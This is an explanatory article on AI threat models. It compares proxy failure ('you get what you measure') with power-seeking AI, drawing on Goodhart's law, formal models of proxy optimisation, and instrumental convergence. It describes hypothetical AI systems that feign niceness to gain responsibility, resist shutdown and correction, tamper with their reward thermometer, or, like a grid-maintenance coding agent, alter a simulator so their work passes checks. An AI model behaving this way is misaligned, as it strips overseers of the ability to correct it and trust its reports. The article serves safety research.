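# Is "you get what you measure" a separate threat from power-seeking AI?

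## Two stories of AI failure and the question of how they relate

"You get what you measure" is an account of how advanced artificial intelligence could permanently damage humanity's future. People come to rely on AI systems that pursue measurable stand-ins for what people want, such as profit or reported satisfaction, and the gap between the stand-ins and what people want widens as the systems grow more capable. The account comes from Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), a post on a forum for AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend. Christiano also described a second story, in which AI systems seek influence for themselves and eventually push humans aside. Researchers had worried about something like the second story for years, usually calling it power-seeking AI. Since the end of 2021, they have disagreed about whether the first story is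 a separate danger or only one way power-seeking AI could come about.

### Basic terms

In this field, a *threat model* is an account of how people might build powerful AI systems and how those systems could then cause an existential catastrophe. Rohin Shah's *The Importance of Threat Models for AI Alignment* calls the first part the development model and the second the risk model. Older arguments imagined a "utility maximiser", a system that always picks the action with the highest score on some fixed measure of how good outcomes are, and that would therefore seek power, survival and resources. Shah objected that this picture had a risk model but no development model, since nobody could say how likely real systems were to fit the description. The picture of today's neural networks growing into something powerful had a development model but lacked a risk model.

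An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or the permanent loss of most of humanity's long-term potential. The second half of the definition covers cases where people survive but lose all say over their future. The *Threat Model Literature Review*, a survey of published threat models, summarises an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith in which the catastrophe is AI systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. The definition excludes any disaster from which people recover, however many it hurts.

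A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of what they want. For example, governments that want prosperity track gross domestic product, which omits much of what makes a country pleasant to live in.

Proxies enter AI through training. Developers start with a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, and run a program that tries the network on tasks, scores the results and nudges the numbers towards whatever scored well. In training by reward, the score can come from a simple rule, such as points in a video game. For many tasks, such as summarising an article, nobody can write a rule that defines a good result. Training by human feedback instead has people rate or compare the summaries. A second network learns to predict their ratings, and those predictions serve as the reward. This lets developers ask for far more than a formula could capture, but the raters'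 approval is still a proxy, and they may prefer a confident summary with a mistake in it to a correct one.

*Specification gaming* means scoring well on the training feedback in a way the designers did not want. A reader of Christiano's post pointed to a boat-racing game that rewarded picking up power-ups, where the AI system kept collecting them and did not finish the race. In *goal misgeneralisation*, the feedback is good, but the system learns a goal that matches the intended one only under training conditions. When conditions change, it competently pursues the wrong goal. Shah's example of such a change was a pandemic. An automated assistant trained in ordinary times might go on skilfully filling its owner's week with face-to-face meetings.

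### The first story: measurable goals crowd out the rest

Christiano thought AI failure would probably differ from the stereotype, at least if progress was slow enough for AI to spread widely through the economy first. In the stereotype, a malicious AI system surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage over everyone else. Both of his stories assume that researchers have failed at "intent alignment", roughly the task of building AI that tries to do what its operators want. The stories share a development model, machine learning by trial and error on a very large scale, but differ in their risk model.

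The first story starts from the fact that trial and error works for some goals and not for others. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can test many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works, or build a model of Bob's behaviour and search it for actions that lead to the vote. There is no such test for helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants. The same difference exists between lowering the number of reported crimes and preventing crime, and between raising a person's reported satisfaction and helping that person live a good life.

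Measurable goals are already easier to pursue than others, so many institutions lean towards them. Machine learning strengthens this tendency because it can try an enormous number of strategies for any goal that can be scored. People still do a good deal to steer society by thinking and talking about the future they want. Christiano expected this kind of reasoning to grow steadily weaker compared with reasoning sharpened by trial and error, until optimisation for easily measured goals determined society's direction.

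People would try to harness this optimisation with proxies, which would work for a time. Profit would at first reflect the value companies deliver to customers, but eventually companies would make most of it by manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extorting and stealing. Investors who wanted to use that profit to change something in the world would end up surrounded by advisers who manipulated them into believing they had changed it. Police forces would reduce complaints and raise the public's reported sense of security, but eventually they would do this by suppressing complaints and hiding their own failures. Legislation that seemed to address real problems would come to undermine people's ability to perceive problems.

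In Christiano's story, people do correct these failures for a while. They notice that a proxy has gone bad, replace it with a better one, and ban the worst abuses. But as the arrangement grows more complex, correcting it becomes too hard for human reasoning, and the work passes to systems that also learn by trial and error and pursue something easy to measure. Late in the story, large attempts at repair meet opposition from "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". Much of the later dispute is about what that phrase implies.

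There may be no moment at which everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. The wider public vaguely senses a problem but pushes for reforms that miss the target, and a country that really slows down soon falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people reasonably disagree about whether something is wrong, because people are getting richer, at least for a while, and the forces taking control out of human hands look much like corporate lobbying. But prosperity is poor evidence that all is well, since looking prosperous is one of the measurable goals the system pursues. People can also reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' implicit purposes are so much worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper". Humans gradually lose any real ability to influence society's direction, and their values become one fairly weak force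 among many.

### The second story: influence-seeking patterns survive training

Some patterns tend to expand their own influence. Christiano's examples are organisms, corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth. Once such a pattern appears in a large system, it tends to spread and can come to dominate unless competition or deliberate effort holds it back.

Machine learning, as he describes it, searches through a vast number of "policies", meaning ways of deciding what to do, and refines the ones that perform well. Once the search reaches policies that understand the world in detail, a policy that wanted influence would also perform well in training, because good performance gets developers to keep a system and give it more responsibility. Such a policy could score well even if the measure were a good one, so this reasoning does not depend on a bad proxy.

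Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such policies. A wide variety of goals lead to seeking influence, while the intended goal is a narrow target, so influence-seekers might be more common. On the other hand, training changes successful policies a little at a time, and a system might settle into doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. This did not reassure him much. If the system's grasp of the intended goal was still imperfect when it reached that level of sophistication, a small increase in influence-seeking would improve its score just as much as a slightly better grasp of the goal. Overall, he judged influence-seeking by default "very plausible". He thought it possible, though less likely, that it would emerge almost every time even if developers made a concerted effort to prevent it.

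Power-seeking would be hard to remove once it arose. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best strategy for a system that seeks responsibility. A detector also has to understand more than the system it checks does. Once AI systems are more sophisticated than people, the detectors have to be automated too, and the same pressure acts on them.

Little of this shows in the early years. Influence-seeking systems make themselves useful by earning money for their owners, giving sensible policy advice and trying to help people feel happy. Occasionally one fails badly, as when an automated company takes the money and runs, or a law enforcement system starts seizing resources and defending itself against attempts to shut it down. These incidents might serve as warnings, but if society handles small failures well, it may never see a medium-sized one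 and may not respond to the general danger.

The breakdown comes when society could no longer recover if many automated systems failed together. At that point, the systems stand to gain more from controlling what is left after a catastrophe than from continuing to cooperate. Christiano expected the trigger to be a period of weakness, such as a war, a serious cyberattack or a natural disaster. A few systems fail, the shock grows, other systems face conditions unlike their training and fail too, and frightened people make things worse. This might look like an ordinary accident from outside, but it leaves humanity sharing the world with capable influence-seeking systems that it probably cannot get rid of. Christiano called this "going out with a bang", though he also allowed for a quiet version in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

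### How the dispute arose

Christiano did not sharply separate the two stories. He expected them to interact, and thought entrenched influence-seeking could quite suddenly turn the world of the first story into a much worse one where humans lose control entirely. He also wrote that no clean line separates a proxy that has broken down completely from a system that was never pursuing it.

The boundary became sharper as other people began to classify the field. In December 2021, Neel Nanda's *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape* sorted alignment research by the reasons behind it and listed the three threat models he considered most prominent. One was the "treacherous turn", in which a system with goals unlike ours behaves well until it is strong enough to take over. His follow-up post changed this heading to "power-seeking AI". Another was "you get what you measure", which he credited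 to the first part of Christiano's post. The third was a failure of coordination among many people and AI systems. Nanda treated inner misalignment, where a system ends up with a different goal from the one its developers trained it on, as a sub-model of the treacherous turn, but he listed "you get what you measure" as a separate threat model.

Nanda called the division his personal take, and when a reader asked how widely others would accept it, he guessed "reasonable but controversial". He noted that much of the safety research at industry laboratories consisted of aligning language models, mostly through human feedback. He put most of that work under "you get what you measure", but said he was open to pushback.

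Within four hours, a commenter named Mauricio asked why it was useful to distinguish sharply between the first two entries on the list. His best guess was that "you get what you measure" was a subset of the treacherous turn. Nanda's reply, ten days later, addressed a separate question Mauricio had asked about coordination failures. Under the follow-up post, Mauricio, now using the username "mau", made the point again at greater length and in terms of power-seeking.

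Those who treat the first story as a separate threat model argue that the pursuit of proxies could deprive humanity of its future even if no AI system sought power. Mauricio argues that proxy failure becomes an existential threat only where AI systems seek power, and that the catastrophic versions of the first story therefore already fall under power-seeking AI.

A third possibility is that proxy failure, where pushing a proxy further worsens the outcome people actually want, is a common cause of several different catastrophes, including a power-seeking takeover. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* suggests how this could happen. It describes four mechanisms by which AI systems that try to do well only in ways people can easily verify might cause catastrophe. In one, the systems produce safety research that looks sound but isn't, leaving people badly prepared for later, more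 dangerous stages of AI development. In another, the systems' desire to do well by easily verified standards gives way over time to more ambitious misaligned motives.

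## Proxy failure: when improving a measure makes things worse

Proxy failure happens only when pushing a proxy further makes things worse, so a badly flawed proxy can still do no harm. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth gives the example of a university department that judges its research by counting publications. At first, research success rises with the count. But the staff have limited time, so to keep raising the count they start giving up things it doesn't measure, such as originality, and the research gets worse. Eventually they publish many variations of the same paper.

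Neth defines proxy failure in terms of utility, a number for how good a state of the world is. True utility covers everything that matters, while proxy utility covers only part of it. Proxy failure happens if true utility eventually falls as someone maximises proxy utility, even if it rises at first.

### Measurement error and harmless proxies

Ordinary measurement error need not lead to proxy failure. Suppose a school admits the pupils who score highest on an entrance test. Some of them had a lucky day, so as a group they are a little less able than their scores suggest. But raising the pass mark still brings in abler pupils.

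Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, make this distinction mathematically. They treat a measure as the sum of the goal and an error. They represent optimisation by considering only cases where the measure exceeds a threshold, then progressively raising that threshold. They examine whether the measure and the goal remain correlated in those cases, and what happens to the goal's average value. This gives four possible outcomes.

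| Outcome | Correlation between measure and goal | Average value of the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign | Fades to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak | Not part of the definition | Stays below some level short of its maximum |
| Strong | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

Proxy failure covers the strong outcome, along with any weak outcome in which the goal falls instead of levelling off.

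The benign outcome occurs when the goal and the error both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error. For example, if the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, then at high thresholds each extra unit on the measure adds about 0.8 units of the goal. The measure becomes almost useless for telling the top candidates apart, but picking high scorers is still the right policy.

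Higher scores can mean worse outcomes when very large errors are more common than in a bell curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) show in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that if extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a case where large errors also tend to occur when the goal is low. The average value of the goal then falls towards zero as the threshold rises, because an extremely high score nearly always results from an extreme error. The harm from using a proxy therefore depends on the pattern of its errors as well as their typical size, and its performance on ordinary cases gives little information about extreme ones.

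### Goodhart's law and its variants

The general idea goes back to the British economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in a 1975 discussion of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is broader than proxy failure, since a measure can stop being informative without anything getting worse.

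Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four mechanisms of proxy failure in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI alignment research organisation, announced the paper in a post, *New paper* (2018), that illustrates each mechanism with basketball.

- **Regressional.** Choosing the highest scores also selects for error. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-foot person in their twenties would probably play worse than the best player, who is only 6 ft 3 in.
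- **Extremal.** Extreme values of the proxy occur in unusual conditions, where the old relationship with the goal no longer holds. The tallest person on record, Robert Wadlow, reached 8 ft 11 in because of a pituitary disorder and needed leg braces to walk.
- **Causal.** The proxy and the goal go together, but changing one does not change the other. Someone who wants to be taller might notice that basketball players are tall and take up basketball.
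- **Adversarial.** Other people respond to the proxy in pursuit of their own goals. Aspiring professionals might lie about their height.

These mechanisms differ in how much harm they do. Regressional error is unavoidable with any inexact measure, but in its simplest form it only makes results worse than the measure suggests. The causal kind often just wastes effort. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes how this could happen in AI training. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a network that predicts human ratings may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Training a model to maximize those scores then produces longer answers that are no better.

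The extremal and adversarial mechanisms can more easily leave people worse off than before. Manheim and Garrabrant repeat a story, possibly apocryphal, about the British authorities in colonial India, who offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to collect it, and there were eventually more cobras than at the start. This adversarial failure depended on breeders with goals of their own, whereas extremal failure requires only enough optimisation to leave the range of conditions in which the proxy worked. Extremal failure is also hard to predict. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes this to the sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up, and Pan et al. (2021), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, found capability thresholds in their experiments beyond which the true reward suddenly dropped.

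### A model of proxies that leave things out

Proxies usually omit something. *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution* gives some practical reasons. People have to choose a proxy with limited time and resources, and the information they most want may not exist yet. Before accepting a study, a journal would like to know whether it will replicate, but nobody can tell at that point.

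Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when an omission of this kind becomes harmful. In their model, a human knows what is good but cannot change the world directly, while a robot can. The model has five parts.

1. **Attributes.** A list of numbers describes the state of the world. Each number is the amount of one thing the human cares about, and each has a lowest possible value.
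2. **A resource limit.** Every attribute uses up resources, so the world cannot have more and more of everything. A state is feasible if it stays within the limit.
3. **True utility.** The human's utility depends on all the attributes and goes up whenever any one of them increases while the others stay the same.
4. **Proxy utility.** The human gives the robot a score to maximise. It depends on only some of the attributes, and it too goes up with each attribute it includes.
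5. **Optimisation.** The robot changes the world gradually, through feasible states, until the proxy score gets as high as it can go or keeps growing without limit.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content online. The designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and true utility is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers use revenue and engagement quality as a proxy. In the simulation, true utility rises at first, then levels off and falls. The same eventually happens whichever two attributes make up the proxy.

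Suppose the robot has settled on a final state in which some attribute the proxy omits is still above its minimum. The robot could reduce that attribute slightly without affecting the proxy score, then use the freed resources to increase an attribute the proxy does include, which would raise the score. The state was therefore not the best one for the proxy. So if the optimisation settles anywhere, it settles where every omitted attribute is at its minimum.

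This does not yet show that the outcome is bad, since the omitted attributes might hardly matter. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called *compactness*. It requires that, for every level of true utility, the set of states that respect the resource limit and reach at least that level is closed and bounded, ignoring the attributes' lowest values for the moment. Roughly, anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must eventually run out of resources or fall below any given level of utility. Diminishing returns can produce this, because each further gain in one attribute is worth less while the sacrifices elsewhere continue.

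Their main theorem is that compactness holds exactly when every incomplete proxy is potentially ruinous. For any level of true utility, however low, optimisation will eventually push the world to that level or below, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. This is true whichever attributes the proxy includes and whatever path the robot takes.

### Neth's objections and two other conditions

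Neth accepts the argument that omitted attributes end up at their minimum but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining proxy failure.

One problem is that, in reality, an omitted attribute may not be able to fall as far as the proviso requires. Neth considers a world with two attributes, happiness and beauty, where true utility is their sum and neither can go below zero. Limited resources mean that a world with no beauty can have at most about 4.25 units of happiness, and someone who maximises happiness alone will end up there. This lowers true utility from 6 to 4.25 if the world started with 3 units of each attribute, but raises it from 4 to 4.25 if the world started with 2 units of each, in which case maximising the proxy is better than doing nothing. Compactness holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why only the first is a failure.

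The condition also excludes too much. It cannot hold if there is any limit to how bad things can get, because the states above a sufficiently low level of utility then include every state, and the set of all states is not compact. But proxy failure can still happen when there is such a limit. Neth shows this by compressing the utilities in the same example to between 0 and 1 while keeping the states in the same order. Compactness fails, but maximising happiness still leads to a state with no beauty, which is far worse than the best one available.

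Neth proposes two conditions instead.

*Minimal Balance* requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, at least one omitted attribute is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, so it can never lead to such a state. The result might still be better than the starting state, as it was for the world that started with 2 units of each.

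*Actual Balance* is stronger. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes the world worse than if nobody had done anything, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of proxy failure. *Actual Balance* also assumes less about value than compactness does, since it needs only a ranking of states, not exact amounts of utility.

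Actual Balance is plausible in many cases. Few people would want a department whose papers had no significance, however many it published. But the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. It rules out any gain elsewhere making up for the complete loss of a certain attribute, so the rest of the argument only has to show that this loss will happen. That step relies on an optimiser that can remove everything the proxy leaves out.

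The results also concern only the long run. Neth points out that they don't show how quickly true utility falls, and that they don't directly cover other kinds of flawed proxy, such as one that includes all the attributes but weights them wrongly.

### A worked example

Suppose three goods share 30 units of some resource. True utility is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts, so each additional unit of a good is worth less than the one before. The proxy is the same sum without the third good. The world starts with 10 units of each good, which maximises true utility. An optimiser then moves resources out of the third good and splits them equally between the other two.

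| Units taken from the third good | Resulting amounts | Proxy utility | True utility | Loss of true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (10, 10, 10) | 6.32 | 9.49 | – |
| 1 | (10.5, 10.5, 9) | 6.48 | 9.48 | 0.06% |
| 5 | (12.5, 12.5, 5) | 7.07 | 9.31 | 1.9% |
| 9 | (14.5, 14.5, 1) | 7.62 | 8.62 | 9.2% |
| 10 | (15, 15, 0) | 7.75 | 7.75 | 18.4% |

The proxy improves at every step while true utility falls. Both of Neth's conditions hold, because the best division includes some of the third good, and no division without it gives a true utility above 7.75, which is below the starting value of 9.49. The theorem based on compactness does not apply, because it depends on what would happen if an amount fell far below zero, and negative amounts have no real square roots.

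Moving the last of the ten units causes about half of the total damage. An optimiser that can move only one unit raises the proxy by about 2.5% and lowers true utility by less than 0.1%. Both this optimiser and one that can move all ten units optimise solely for the same flawed proxy.

Whether maximising a bad proxy does harm also depends on the starting point. If the world begins with (28, 1, 1), true utility is 7.29. Suppose the optimiser first evens out the two goods it counts, reaching (14.5, 14.5, 1). True utility rises to 8.62. Moving the last unit of the third good to the other two then lowers it to 7.75. Actual Balance fails here, and even fully maximising the proxy leaves true utility higher than at the start, though stopping one step earlier would have been better.

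### How much the optimiser controls

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the robot's proxy omits things people value, so the robot does harm by reallocating what it already controls. It does not take resources from anyone, resist correction or compete with people for influence. This supports the view that proxy failure can do serious damage without any AI system seeking power.

But the model gives the robot enormous power from the start. The human can act only through the robot, and the robot is "constrained only by the feasibility requirement". In the worked example, this power lets the robot move ten units rather than one. If other people control most of the third good, or keep replenishing it, the robot cannot deplete it. Neth makes a similar point about changes in the world unrelated to the optimisation: "Lack of control might prevent proxy failure." He adds that it would be unwise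 to count on this.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the same dependence in terms of capability. They observe that most known cases of specification gaming have been harmless. An untrained humanoid robot that moves at random will fall over and lie there, doing neither good nor harm, but a superintelligent robot maximising an arbitrary score might rearrange the whole world to raise it. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable system can maximise a score without catastrophe only if the score contains an impractically large amount of information about what people want. They also prove that with the right limit on capability, even a score containing very little of this information can lead to better results than an untrained system would achieve. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

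The catastrophe result rests on strong assumptions. The basic version assumes that learning how good one outcome is gives no information about any other, which is not true of most real preferences. An extension allows the system to generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

Their example of a catastrophe is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. The agent's score depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes tests in a simulator. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and changes the simulator so that its code still passes. These changes put the grid at risk of a catastrophic blackout. The agent needed only the access its job gave it, although changing the simulator also disabled one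 of the checks on its work.

The mathematics does not show whether catastrophes of this kind generally involve power-seeking. The system in the model picks the highest-scoring course of action available. Some options might use only the access it already has, while others might involve getting more. The theorem covers both without distinguishing them.

The proposed remedies also depend on who has control. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a robot does no harm if it can leave every omitted attribute unchanged, but they acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. Their other remedy is to let the human replace the proxy at regular intervals, each time choosing for the robot to improve the attributes that currently add the most true utility for the resources they use. At (28, 1, 1) in the worked example, the human would choose a proxy made of the second and third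 goods, then replace it before the first good became too scarce.

This works only if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. If it can destroy a large amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately. Neth objects that choosing the right attributes each time requires measuring the things the proxy left out because they were hard to measure. He suggests the less demanding rule of stopping whenever things seem to be getting worse and then looking for a better proxy. Even this requires people to notice the decline, which may be slow to appear or have several possible causes.

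Both remedies also require that people can still change the proxy or stop the system. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell state that the robot must not hinder the human's ability to adjust its goal, and Neth's rule assumes that the system will let people switch it off. As long as this holds, people can limit the damage from a bad proxy. The model does not explain how an optimiser would come to control so much, or why people could not take that control back. People might have handed it over willingly and become dependent on the system, or the system might have acquired it because more control meant a higher score.

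## Power-seeking: what counts, and when a proxy goal leads to it

An AI system can gain control of a great deal without trying to. A firm might give its trading software more money every year because the software earns more than the staff. Some people would call this AI gaining power, while others would reserve "power-seeking" for software that schemes to get the money. This difference in usage explains part of the disagreement about Christiano's first story.

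### Four meanings of power-seeking

Power-seeking most often means seeking power as a means to something else. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, argues that capable systems that make plans will by default have reasons to gain and keep power, because power helps them achieve their objectives. His concern is misaligned power-seeking, which a later edition of the report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), defines as a system actively trying to gain or keep power in ways its designers did not intend, because of a problem with its objectives.

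Many harmful failures fall outside this definition. A system that loses money because it misjudges a share price has done something unintended, but its objective was fine. Carlsmith also describes a system that runs an electricity grid and is meant to supply two towns but supplies only one in certain storms. Its objective is faulty and people may suffer, but the system has not tried to gain anything. It would be seeking power if it hacked into other computers to find better ways to supply that town, or resisted engineers who tried to take the grid away from it.

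The alignment team at Google DeepMind used the word in the same way. According to *X-Risk Scenarios*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety organisation CeSIA, the team's consensus threat model involves a system that seeks power because power helps it achieve its main objectives.

A system might also want power for its own sake. Carlsmith thinks training could produce such a system if gaining power correlated with good performance, but he sets the possibility aside. Some of the influence-seekers in Christiano's second story may be systems of this kind, since he imagines policies that simply want influence.

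In a third usage, power-seeking can come from selection alone, without any system wanting power or planning for it. Suppose a developer keeps whichever version of an assistant people use most. Versions that make people dependent on them will tend to survive, even if none of them can represent that it is competing. A commenter on the forum post *What is the basis for a belief in power-seeking?* distinguishes optimisation applied to an AI system from optimisation applied by it, and sees the danger in the second. All the optimisation in this example is of the first kind. The developer applies it, though a market could too.

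Finally, people can hand power to AI systems, which may end up controlling most of what matters. Calling this "power-seeking" is a stretch, since no one has to be seeking anything. Carlsmith excludes this case. He wants to avoid disempowerment that out-of-control systems impose on people, and he does not assume that humans should always keep power.

Without further qualification, then, power-seeking means acquiring or keeping resources, access or freedom from correction as a means to some further goal.

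### Three test cases

The four meanings give different verdicts on the same systems.

| | Recommender that ranks videos by expected viewing time | Profit-maximising system whose owners keep raising its budget | System that resists correction only because correction would lower its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power as a means | Only if it plans to make viewers dependent | Only if it acts in order to get or keep the budget | Yes |
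| Power for its own sake | No | Only if it would give up profit for a larger budget | No |
| Selection without a plan | Yes, if the company keeps the versions that hold viewers longest | Yes, if owners move money to whichever systems grow fastest | No, because it has a reason for resisting |
| People hand it over | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether the recommender counts as power-seeking depends on the definition. Two people who agree on everything it does to viewers, the news they see and the politicians they elect could still disagree if one thinks power-seeking requires a plan and the other thinks a tendency to gain influence is enough.

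It is hard to decide what the owners of the profit-maximising system intended. Buying a competitor to raise next year's profit is power-seeking they probably wanted, while hiding losses to stop them cutting its budget is misaligned power-seeking. In intermediate cases, designers think a system will probably seek power in ways they would dislike, but deploy it anyway. Carlsmith counts such behaviour as unintended but admits that this "isn't particularly principled".

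The third system seeks control only as a means to another goal. Under Carlsmith's definition, this is the central case of power-seeking. His examples include resisting retraining and shutdown.

A narrower test would exclude it. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* says a system is trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts the plan will help bring about a takeover. A system that disables its off switch to finish a task is seeking power but may not be seeking a takeover. Marklund and colleagues' coding agent, which disables a check on its own work, is a similar borderline case.

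### From a proxy goal to power-seeking

Carlsmith's full argument has six steps, each of which assumes the ones before it.

1. By 2070, people can affordably build systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring significant power, such as scientific research and military strategy. These systems make plans in pursuit of objectives and understand what gaining power over humans would lead to.
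2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, in any situation they meet, are much harder to build than systems that sometimes would but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, causing more than a trillion dollars of damage in total.
5. The problem grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity.
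6. This is an existential catastrophe.

In 2021 he put the probability of all six at about 5%. By May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%.

Proxies help explain why the third step might be true, since developers may be unable to give a system an objective that captures everything they want. But a faulty objective does not by itself give a system a reason to seek power, so Carlsmith connects the two through *instrumental convergence*, the idea that the same intermediate goals are useful for many final goals. These include survival, better technology, more resources and preventing changes to one's objectives. He treats the connection as an empirical claim that could be false. For instance, a system running an electricity grid might plan carefully to favour one town but never consider plans that involve gaining power. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard to arrange, because the system would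 have to keep overlooking plans that it could see would work.

Rohin Shah's "program search" argument, which appears in the *Threat Model Literature Review*, describes how a flawed objective could lead to power-seeking within a single system. Shah treats training as a search through possible programs. The search makes a small random change to a program, keeps the change if the program now does better at its training tasks, and repeats this a very large number of times. Planning helps with many hard tasks, so the search may arrive at a program that works roughly like this:

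1. Generate possible plans.
2. Predict the consequences of each.
3. Score those consequences on some metric.
4. Carry out the plan with the highest score.

Suppose the metric is the number of paperclips in the world. Shah compares three plans.

| Plan | Extra paperclips |
|---|---|
| Output the meaningless string "xpiqn" forever | About zero |
| Order paperclips with the designers' money until they notice and switch the system off | About a million |
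| Do what people want while secretly looking for a security flaw, then use it to make copies, prevent shutdown and work out the most efficient way to make paperclips | An astronomical number |

The program picks the third plan, although nothing in the program refers to power. Acquiring resources and preventing shutdown are parts of the plan that yields the most paperclips.

The metric must meet two conditions for this to happen. It must be misaligned, meaning that it differs significantly from how people would judge the outcome. It must also be "resource-unbounded", so that a system with significantly more resources can always do significantly better on it. Many ordinary proxies come close to meeting the second condition. In the earlier square-root example, doubling the resources from 30 units to 60 raises the proxy's best possible score from 7.75 to 10.95, and adding more would keep raising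 it. Profit is similar, but a rating out of ten from a fixed group of customers is not, since it can't go above ten.

The metric inside the program may differ from the one developers used in training. If they never rewarded paperclips, the failure is goal misgeneralisation, and better measurement might not have prevented it. The example applies to Christiano's first story only if a system adopts the proxy it was trained on.

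The *Review* also raises doubts about the search. No real computer could examine every plan, so a trained program would at best approximate the search, and nobody knows how closely. The third plan is also more complicated than the other two, so it is less likely to come up. One reply is that many other dangerous plans are simple to describe.

### When the proxy is the reward itself

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that improving the proxy would not solve the problem for one kind of system. Their agent learns what its goal is by observing rewards, but no observation can show whether the goal is the thing the reward stands for or the reward itself.

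Suppose developers reward an agent for keeping a room at a certain temperature, which they measure with a thermometer. From the agent's perspective, the reward could depend on the room's temperature or on the thermometer's reading. It can test which by warming the thermometer while the room stays cold. If the reward follows the reading, the agent learns that tampering with the thermometer works better than heating the room, and a more accurate thermometer wouldn't change that.

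According to the *Review*, the argument needs seven assumptions. Five are about how the agent thinks: it plans over the long term to achieve a goal in an unfamiliar environment, identifies possible goals at least as well as a human does, investigates rationally when it is uncertain, has no strong built-in bias towards the intended goal, and expects to lose little by running the experiment. The other two are about what it can do: an agent with enough actions available can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out, and a sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable opponent at any game it is possible to win.

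The danger of an agent tampering with a thermometer is that it would then have reason to protect its rewards from anyone who might interfere. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* reports the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent would outcompete people for energy and leave none for growing food. The *Review* finds the arguments for this last stage brief and somewhat weak. It also objects that Cohen and colleagues assume the agent will try to maximise reward, when training might have given it some other motive.

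*Clarifying AI X-risk* lists this as a case where specification gaming alone leads to misaligned power-seeking. If the assumptions hold, a system that pursues its measure competently enough will eventually seek power, however good the measure is. The first assumption may be the hardest to accept. The systems in Christiano's first story pursue measurable goals, but he does not say that each makes long-term plans to protect its own score.

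### Having a use for power and pursuing it

The fact that power would be useful to a system does not show that the system will pursue it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: certain things, such as power, would make a wide range of goals more likely to be achieved.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
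- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad, a philosopher, accepts that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Far fewer people pursue total control over humanity than money. The argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim, and he thinks the argument's defenders have mostly argued for the first two.

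Some researchers have tried to support the argument with mathematics. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 model by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and each state carries a reward. They define the power of a state *s* as

Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in the state, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent could collect from there by making the best choices. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the average is over the reward functions the agent might have. So a state has more power if an agent in it could do well at many different goals.

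Turner and colleagues then consider all the ways of reshuffling rewards among the states. They prove that if one state offers all the options of another state and more, at least as many reshufflings favour the first state as favour the second. In their model, a shut-down agent's only option is to stay shut down, so most reshufflings give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown.

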